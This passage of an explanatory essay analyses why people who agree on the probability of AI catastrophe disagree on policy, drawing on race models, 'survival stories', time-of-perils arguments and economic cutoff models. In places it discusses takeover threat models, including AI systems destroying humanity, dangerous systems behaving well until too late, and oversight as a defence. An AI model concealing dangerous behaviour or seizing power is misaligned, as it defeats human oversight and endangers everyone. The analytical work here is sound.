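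The exception matters for the AI dispute because it also covers "ought implies can". If a halt is impossible, no possible future contains one, so nobody can mark such a future as ideal. "Governments ought to halt AI" is then false under every set of standards. So facts alone can refute Ruth's recommendation, even though they can't establish it. But Omar would have to show that a halt is actually impossible, and people often call things impossible when they are only difficult or unlikely.

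Pigden argues that Russell's proof of Hume's Law doesn't support some readers' conclusion that moral claims are mere opinion. Russell also proves that facts about the past don't logically imply substantive claims about the future, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future can't be true. So no record of what AI systems have done so far implies that they will or won't kill everyone. Forecasters have to add assumptions about how the future will resemble the past. Ruth needs further assumptions, about what matters and what is permissible, to get from a forecast to recommending a halt.

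### Could a promise create the duty?

In 1964 John Searle, an American philosopher whom Russell lists among those who reject some form of Hume's Law, tried to derive an "ought" from a fact about the words someone spoke. In his example, Jones tells Smith that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars. In normal circumstances, saying this is making a promise. Anyone who makes a promise places himself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation to pay and, other things being equal, ought to pay.

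Critics replied that Searle had relied on a moral rule, that people ought to keep their promises. A visiting anthropologist could report that Jones had done what the locals call promising without accepting that Jones ought to pay. Searle answered that this rule is part of what promising means, so he didn't need to add it as a moral premise.

Even if Searle was right, his method works only if somebody has made a commitment. Suppose an AI company has promised to stop training any model that tests show could evade human control, and a model then fails the tests. Searle could derive that the company ought to stop training that model, other things being equal. But the duty would come from the promise and apply only to that company. Ruth wants governments to act because of the size of the risk, whether or not they have promised anything.

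### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Ruth could also try to get from a claim about risk to a recommendation by saying that AI isn't safe, instead of quoting a probability. Some words both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stevenson notes that people who call an act courageous mean that someone did it in spite of fear, and are also praising it.

The word "safe" also contains a judgment. Two engineers could agree that a system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a deadly accident but disagree about whether it is safe, because calling it safe means judging that the chance is low enough to accept. "Risk" contains a judgment too, since people talk about the risk of losing money on a lottery ticket but not the risk of winning. So does "catastrophe", since someone who was glad that an event had happened would hardly call it one.

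Philippa Foot used the word "rude" in 1958 to argue that facts can lead to evaluations. Anyone who understands the word and accepts that someone caused offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept the criticism that they were rude. "Dangerous" may work the same way. If an activity has a one in five chance of killing everybody, it would be odd to deny that it is dangerous. But this gives Ruth only an evaluation, not a recommendation. John agreed that football was dangerous and still wanted to play, and a mountaineer can call a climb dangerous and still think it worth doing.

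Such words also make it easy to change the subject without anyone noticing. Stevenson observed that a word like "democracy" can keep its favourable tone while people change what they apply it to. Suppose a company starts to call any model "safe" if it refuses to write insults. Announcing a "safe" model may reassure customers as much as before, even though the company has told them nothing about extinction.

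### When can facts settle what to do?

Much of this can seem pedantic, because people usually leave out premises that both sides take for granted. A doctor who tells a patient that he has appendicitis and will probably die without an operation doesn't need to add that he would rather live. In many arguments, the two sides share such premises and disagree only about the facts.

Hume himself wrote that reason can influence what people do, because they can use it to discover that something they would want exists or how to get what they already want. He imagines seeing a fruit in the distance, wrongly supposing that it is delicious, and then choosing the wrong way to reach it. Both mistakes are about facts, and better information would correct them. Hare also exempted hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you want to be in London by noon, take the early train", from his rule. This example is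 phrased as a command but states a fact about which train gets there in time.

Most people on both sides of the AI debate want humanity to survive, which is why Katja Grace could argue that the dispute is mostly about facts. If Ruth and Omar cared only about minimizing the risk of extinction, they could let whoever was best at forecasting the effects of policies choose one.

But they also want other things. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 5%, while strict safeguards would cut it to 8% and bring new medicines ten years earlier than a halt would. Ruth and Omar both want humanity to survive and both want the medicines, but they can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether getting the medicines ten years earlier is worth three percentage points of extra risk. If the safeguards would also cut the risk to 5%, they would be as good as a halt for survival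 and better for medicine. The facts would then settle the choice between the two, unless the safeguards had some other drawback or involved something impermissible. Ruth and Omar can't work out which of these situations they are in from the 20% alone, because it is the chance of extinction under present policies, not under a halt or new safeguards.

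## Which probabilities does a decision depend on?

To choose between a halt and present policies, Ruth and Omar need to know the probability of catastrophe if governments halt AI and the probability if they don't. These are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of an outcome given a certain action or fact. The choice depends on the difference between the two, which Ruth and Omar can't work out from an overall p(doom) because that figure is an average of both.

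### How can the same p(doom) support opposite recommendations?

Suppose governments are considering a pause, and Ruth and Omar both think it has a 25% chance of happening. Both also put p(doom) at 20%, this time as an overall forecast that allows for a possible pause. Ruth thinks a pause would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, because researchers would use the time to make AI safer. Omar thinks a pause would raise the risk from 18% to 26%, because careful developers would obey it and less careful ones would gain ground.

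| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Omar | 26% | 18% | 20% |

Ruth's total is a quarter of 5% plus three quarters of 25%, which is 1.25% + 18.75% = 20%. Omar's is a quarter of 26% plus three quarters of 18%, which is 6.5% + 13.5% = 20%. Ruth should recommend the pause unless the benefits lost through delay are worth more than a 20-point cut in the risk. Omar should oppose it even if no benefits would be lost, because he thinks the pause would raise the risk by eight points.

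Their views could be much further apart than this. With the same two figures, one person might put the risk at zero with a pause and 26.7% without one, while another might put it at 80% with a pause and zero without one.

Ruth and Omar can agree on what their estimate assumes and still disagree about a pause. If both put the probability of catastrophe at 20% under present policies, Ruth can expect a pause to lower it to 5% while Omar expects a pause to raise it to 26%. Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt's argument about how much a delay would help was about the probability of catastrophe with a delay.

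The case for a pause can be strong even when p(doom) is low. Suppose Mei is 90% sure that governments will pause, and puts the risk at 1% if they do and 30% if they don't. Her p(doom) is only 3.9%, but she thinks a pause would cut the risk by 29 points, which is more than Ruth thinks it would. If governments took Mei's 3.9% as a reason not to pause, the risk by her estimate would be 30%. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical analysis by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive AI, suggests that for choosing a safety strategy, the probability of doom given that strategy may be more relevant than the overall probability.

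Even the conditional probabilities can mislead if a pause is a sign of danger as well as a remedy for it. Suppose that if AI proves hard to control, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a pause and 30% with one. If AI proves easier to control, the risk is 10% without a pause and 5% with one. If governments pause only when AI proves hard to control, a forecaster would correctly expect a 30% risk in futures with a pause and a 10% risk in futures without one. A pause would seem to triple the risk, although it halves the risk in both situations. Governments need to know how a pause would change the risk in the situation they are in.

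### What if rivals keep going?

Omar's figures make sense if a pause would stop only some developers. In a simple example, two companies are equally likely to be the first to build very powerful AI. The risk is 10% if the careful company is first and 26% if the careless one is. Without a pause, the risk is the average, 18%. If only the careful company pauses, the careless one will be first and the risk rises to 26%.

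Ruth may be imagining a pause that binds both companies. If so, she and Omar could agree about the effects of each kind of pause and disagree only because they mean different things by "pause". Or they could both mean an international agreement but disagree about whether countries would obey it. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues argue that a European ban would probably do little to reduce the total harm, since the United States and China would carry on.

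A pause might also raise the risk after it ends. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, consider a ban on deploying powerful AI that still lets companies research it. Investors could keep funding the research until the ban ended, and companies would then release very capable systems all at once. Sterri and Skjelbred think this could be more dangerous than releasing systems gradually and testing them in the real world. This is an argument against banning only deployment, and they favour a lasting ban on the research.

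Even developers who fear a disaster can have a reason to cut precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why, using a simple model of a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

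A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If the AI works, which happens with probability *s*, the team gains *e* by winning instead of a rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster if it wins has risen by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

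The teams stop changing their precautions when the gain equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. Setting *se*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if μ is at least *en*.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. The two hostile teams would both be better off if they agreed to take full precautions. Each would then have an even chance of a safe victory, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 at the equilibrium. But either team could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to check on each other.

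Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. When both capabilities are known, a team with only a narrow lead has to cut precautions to stay in front.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model leaves out governments, customers and smaller accidents that might warn the teams. The model also supports Omar's worry less than it might seem to. If one of the five hostile teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. Withdrawal helps because every team in the model takes the same precautions, so the team that leaves is no more careful than those that remain. To support his worry, Omar needs evidence that the developers who would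 obey a pause are safer than those who wouldn't. The case for a joint pause is stronger, because the equilibrium arises only when each team chooses alone.

### Four ways to survive

People who agree on the total risk can also differ on what would save us. Cappelen and colleagues start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They divide the ways this could happen into four "survival stories" and argue that each favours a different response.

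| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Work on less dramatic harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI powerful enough | Using AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us | Research on AI goals, and treating AI systems well enough that they have less reason for conflict |
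| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy us | Tools for monitoring AI and shutting it down |

Cappelen and colleagues find serious problems with all four. A great deal of money and talent is going into overcoming the scientific barriers. A ban requires cooperation between competitors who each want the benefits of AI. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources, whatever their goals are. Oversight has to keep working for a few thousand years, because that is how long a period of survival they ask about. A yearly risk of 0.1% compounds to about 63% over a thousand years.

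They treat the stories as layers of protection, so disaster happens only if all four fail. To calculate p(doom), they multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. If each chance is 10% instead, p(doom) rises to about 66%, and if each is 90%, it falls to 0.01%. Moderate disagreements about each layer can therefore produce very large disagreements about p(doom).

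As with Growiec and Prettner's steps, people can reach the same total from different figures. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an "alignment fan" who gives the technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chances of failure are then 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%. A "ban fan" who instead gives a ban 50% and alignment 20% gets the same total, because they are multiplying the same four chances of failure.

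Suppose a given sum could raise the chance of either a ban or alignment by 10 percentage points. For the alignment fan, spending it on alignment would cut p(doom) to 17.3%, and spending it on a ban would cut it only to 18.9%. For the ban fan, the figures are reversed. Improving a layer helps more when the other layers are likely to fail, so each should spend the money on the layer they already trust most. This assumes that the money buys the same improvement in both. If it could raise the chance of a ban by 20 points instead, the alignment fan should also spend it on a ban, which would cut p(doom) to 16.2%.

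Sometimes one route gets in the way of another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a new system gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity. Someone who relies on oversight wants to prevent every accident, but someone who relies on a ban may worry that this also prevents the warning that would make a ban possible. This could affect which laws they support. A licensing scheme tries to stop dangerous products before release, while liability rules make companies pay after an accident, so Cappelen and colleagues think that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer liability.

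They stress that they only want to be ready to use accidents that happen, and don't want anyone to cause them. Sterri and Skjelbred still doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. Companies might also dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, and dangerous AI systems might behave well until it is too late to stop them.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use public anger about job losses. They argue that rapid automation could unite workers across countries behind a ban, while gradual automation would give politicians time to calm people with small concessions. Their strategy might mean supporting policies that speed up automation in the short run. Someone could therefore agree with Ruth that humanity needs a ban and with Omar that AI should spread faster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protests against automation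 have usually delayed it without stopping it, and that AI becomes harder to give up as more of the economy relies on it.

### Have we missed a way to survive?

An estimate of p(doom) based on the survival stories can be too high if the stories leave out other ways to survive. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) gives the example of a world with many extremely powerful AI systems. Some of them might have goals that conflict with ours, and people might be unable to control them, but if one tried to take over, the others could stop it. Similarly, no single human has destroyed humanity, because nobody is powerful enough to do it alone.

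People can't sensibly estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of, so adding a fifth category for "anything else" wouldn't solve the problem. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on p(doom). The more traditional method, which adds up the chances of particular disasters, gives a lower bound because it can miss disasters. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

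Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You can list the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, and it would be strange if the friend stayed away for any other reason. However, people know these reasons because they have been to many parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so it is harder to be confident that a list of ways to survive is nearly complete.

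Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. If it has a 25% chance of working when the other four have failed, the alignment fan's estimate falls from 21.6% to 16.2%. The example also suggests another policy of not letting one AI system become far more powerful than the rest. But they aren't sure many powerful systems would be safer. The systems might fight each other instead of bargaining, or the ones that care about people might be weaker than the others.

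Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks the method can make p(doom) too low. He argues that someone with no idea how likely each layer is to work should reach a higher figure than the calculation first suggests, because of how the layers are related. The critics therefore disagree about both the direction and the size of the error.

### Does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

Preventing extinction is more valuable if humanity would then have a long future. Its value therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, which a p(doom) for this century leaves out. Thorstad uses this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to challenge the natural thought that reducing risk is more valuable when the risk is higher.

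He starts with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + ... = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

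Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, but doesn't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, *v*, and the expected value of the later ones, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The policy's value does not depend on *r*, because *r* cancels out. If *r* is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the policy is worth half a century. If *r* is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the policy is again worth half a century. A pessimist thinks the policy is more likely to prevent a disaster this century, but also expects the next one sooner.

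If policies cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes them less valuable. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% per century, but half a century when it is 2%. Even a permanent cut isn't worth much if the risk is high. A policy that lowered the risk in every century from 20% to 18% would be worth only five ninths of a century.

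Even a tenth of a century of human existence is worth a great deal, since billions of people live through it. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else. In this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its present level is worth a trillionth of a century of human existence, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

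The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the high risk lasts for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level. Call the value of the safe future after that *V*. To reach it, humanity has to survive this century and then another *N* − 1 dangerous ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)*V*.

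The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is never worth more than *v*. The second part covers the safe future, which can be worth far more. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. His results, in centuries of human existence, include these:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
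|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Two people can therefore agree that this century's risk is 20% and that a policy would cut it to 18%, yet one can value the policy at 160 centuries and the other at a tenth of a century. If the period of danger is short, a higher estimate of the present risk also strengthens the case for action. For example, if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries when the present risk is 20%, but only about two when it is 2%.

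Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. He argues that countries often leave safety spending to each other, in reply to the hope that richer societies will spend more on it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. In a later paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad again argues that high estimates of the risk weaken the case that reducing it is astronomically important.

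He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for example by controlling civilisation and managing every other risk. This possibility could be decisive for Ruth and Omar. If Omar believes it, he has a reason to want safe AI eventually, because a permanent halt would leave humanity exposed to engineered diseases and nuclear war for longer. But he also has a strong reason to accept a pause that would make AI more likely to be safe, since the long future he hopes for depends on surviving AI's arrival.

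### How precise does p(doom) need to be?

If so much depends on other probabilities, it may not be worth arguing about whether p(doom) is 5% or 50%. The online essay *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* takes this view for any value from 1% to 99%. Its author thinks a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem less likely than that to cause one. The author also thinks people should try as many safety projects as possible, and that the list of projects would be much the same at 1% as at 99%.

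A commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, saying that reliable, widely trusted estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing the risk. Such estimates could help people divide money between causes. They could also determine whether a policy is good or bad, particularly in a race. A government that fears a rival's use of AI has to decide how much risk of an accident to accept to win, which requires comparing the two dangers.

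Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to winning the AI race safely, 0.9 to its rival winning safely, and 0 to extinction. If it develops AI carefully, it has a 30% chance of winning. If it rushes, it has a 70% chance of winning, but the risk of an accident that causes extinction doubles, whoever wins. When the risk with careful development is 1%, rushing has the higher expected value, 0.95 compared with 0.92. When the risk is 10%, careful development is better, 0.84 compared with 0.78. The government should switch from rushing to careful development when this risk exceeds about 4%, which is well inside the range that the essay treats as unimportant.

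The level of risk above which a government shouldn't rush also depends on how much it fears its rival. If it values the rival's safe victory half as much as its own, it should rush unless the risk with careful development is above about 19%. Two governments that both put that risk at 10% could therefore make opposite choices because one is more hostile to its rival than the other.

The essay's author replied that it is more useful to know how much people can change p(doom), and argued that cutting it from 10% to 1% improves the expected value of the future tenfold, just as cutting it from 99% to 90% does. The tenfold figure is correct only for the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, an improvement of a tenth. But both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are worth the same if survival is equally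 valuable in both cases. The author's main point holds for choosing between projects with known effects on the risk.

The author also said that in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make governments and companies very cautious. But the racing government can take the 1% seriously and still rush, because it thinks the rival is the greater danger. When another commenter suggested that precision is unimportant only beyond the order of magnitude, the author agreed that this was probably a better way to put it. That is a large concession, because it means the difference between 1% and 10% can matter.

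How precise an estimate people need depends on where their decision would change. If the government that should change its mind at 4% is sure only that the risk is between 10% and 90%, it already knows enough to decide to develop AI carefully. If its range is 1% to 10%, a better estimate could change its policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply estimates good enough for governments to use. If they are right, a government also can't rely on a confident estimate of 1% to justify rushing.

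## How much risk are the benefits of AI worth?

Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that building powerful AI carries a 20% chance of extinction, that never building it carries none, and that AI will bring great benefits if it doesn't kill everyone. They can still disagree about how much better life with successful AI would be, and so about how much extinction risk is worth taking to get it.

Give extinction a value of 0, which assumes that nothing valuable outlives us, including the AI systems. If life without AI is worth 70 and life with successful AI is worth 100, a gamble on AI with a risk of *x* has an expected value of (1 − *x*) × 100. This is more than 70 as long as *x* is below 30%. The 30% is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given set of values still favours going ahead. In general,

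risk cutoff = 1 − (value of life without AI ÷ value of life with successful AI).

If Omar holds these values, he should accept a 20% risk. If Ruth thinks life with successful AI would be worth only 75, her cutoff is about 7%, so she should refuse it.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) tried to base such values on what people already seem to think their lives are worth. He imagines a society that can run AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a risk δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*).

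To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors consume the same amount for ever afterwards. The society should choose the *T* that maximises

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*. Being dead has a utility of 0. The size of the population and the weight given to the future don't affect the best *T*, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally.

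Jones next needs to know how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. He uses American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for consumption per person, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. If *v* stands for this multiple, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* < *g*.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. If the value of life, *v*, is six times consumption, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the society should start using AI. But *v* rises as people get richer, and the society should switch AI off once it reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain.

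How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and consumption must rise 55-fold for *v* to reach 10. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If present consumption is 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich, and always below 7. The multiple *v* is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer.

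| Curvature of utility | Years of AI at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

People who agree on the growth rate and on a 1% annual risk can therefore disagree about whether to run AI for two years or forty. At a 2% annual risk, they should all switch it off immediately, because a year of that risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while AI still brings only 10% growth. This holds for any annual risk above 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%, whatever the curvature. Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2%, but they illustrate how a small change in the estimated risk can lead people with very different values to the same decision.

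The 40-year figure also depends on assuming that the economy stops growing when AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, assumes instead that it grows by 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over time. With a curvature very close to 1, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Two people with the same utility function may accept different levels of risk from AI if one is poorer than the other. If the function has a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so they should be willing to start AI at any annual risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse any annual risk above about 0.8%. Jones expects rich people to be much less willing to gamble for this reason.

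### Risk cutoffs for a single gamble

In a richer version of the model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole danger is a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average. Jones calculated these risk cutoffs:

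| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, people would refuse infinite wealth if it came with an 8% risk, because their utility can rise only from 6 to 7 however rich they become. Ordinary growth would take them much of the way there anyway. With log utility there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often assume a curvature above 1.

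Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because, in this model, extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which alone would justify a 25% risk. The gain is only a third, even though lives are twice as long, because Jones gives later years less weight. A forecast about medicine can therefore matter more than one about the economy. Someone with a curvature of 2 should accept a 20% risk if AI would double lifespans, but not for infinite wealth alone.

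### When does a shared estimate settle the choice?

Suppose Ruth's curvature is 2 and Omar's is 1.01, and both expect AI to bring 10% growth but not longer lives. Ruth's cutoff is then 4.9% and Omar's is 35%. Both should go ahead if they agree that the risk is 2%, and both should refuse if they agree that it is 50%. If they agree on 20%, or any other figure between their cutoffs, Omar should go ahead and Ruth should refuse.

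Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe will still make different choices if that probability falls between their cutoffs, and the same choice otherwise. A larger group will be divided if it falls between the group's lowest cutoff and its highest. The cutoffs in Jones's main table run from 1.9% to 95.1%. The median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, Bengio's 20% and the 50% listed for Hinton all fall within that range, so none of them would settle the choice for a group whose cutoffs spanned the table.

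A less varied group could easily agree on what to do. If everyone has a curvature of 2 or 3 and nobody expects longer lives, the cutoffs run only from 1.9% to 7.1%. Everyone should then refuse if the risk of catastrophe is 20%. They should also refuse if one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 60%, since both estimates are above every cutoff.

The cutoffs also depend partly on forecasts of AI's benefits. If a biologist convinces Ruth that AI would double lifespans, her cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. She should then accept a 20% risk, as Omar does, even though her p(doom) and her values haven't changed.

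Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. He notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply only then. His cutoffs therefore mark when having AI is better than never having it, and a person can believe that it is better and still want to wait.

### A chance to live for 1,400 years

The paper that Häggström criticised, Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), centres on longer lives. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today would live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

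If superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. This is the same cutoff calculation as before, but with years of life as the measure of value. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the cutoff is 33%, or 67% if it would also make life twice as good.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks critics of AI are wrong to compare building it to Russian roulette. A healthy person who refuses to play goes on living, but about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die within about a century unless medicine changes radically.

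A patient may still refuse the operation, because the 97% figure assumes that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom accepts that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. Those who would refuse value later years less than earlier ones. To account for this, he uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, taken from research in health economics. This lowers the cutoff only to about 93% when the choice is between 40 certain years and a chance of 1,400. But someone who thinks 1,400 years would be just twice as good as 40 has a cutoff of 50%.

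### How long is it worth waiting?

The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to build it later, when it is safer. Bostrom models this by supposing that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same proportion every year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). While people wait, a fraction *m*₀ = 1/40 of them die each year. After a successful launch, this falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. His formula for the best waiting time implies that people alive today live longest on average if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

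(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk never falls, *r* is 0 and the formula gives 97% again. If it falls by 10% a year, the figure is 19%. A person who would accept a 97% risk when the alternative is never should therefore hold out for a 19% risk when waiting makes AI safer at that rate. The starting risk *p*₀ isn't in the formula, so it affects how long to wait but not how safe AI should be at launch. These waiting times follow:

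| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% or less | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% or less | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% or less | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 20%, Bostrom finds that only a short wait is worthwhile when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. He finds long waits worthwhile mainly when the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a rate between these extremes.

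He then varies the values. A discount rate of 3% a year, which gives less weight to later years, favours waiting longer because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, a discount rate can favour launching sooner, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off also favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

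The same formula shows how far people's interests can differ. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live eight more years should want a launch once the risk is below about 54%, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait until it is below 13%. At a risk of 20%, the older person should want an immediate launch and the younger one a wait of about four years, even if both care only about living as long as possible. Many older people would choose differently because they care about their grandchildren, though Bostrom points out that the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

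Bostrom's advice on pauses, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on when safety research makes the most progress. Until someone has an AI that is ready to launch, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once the real system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown. Under these assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months or years after the system is ready. It can also make sense to reach that point sooner, so that the rapid progress begins sooner.

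Tests would make a fixed launch date unnecessary. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, and an unsafe system is more likely to fail each test than a safe one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, but this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

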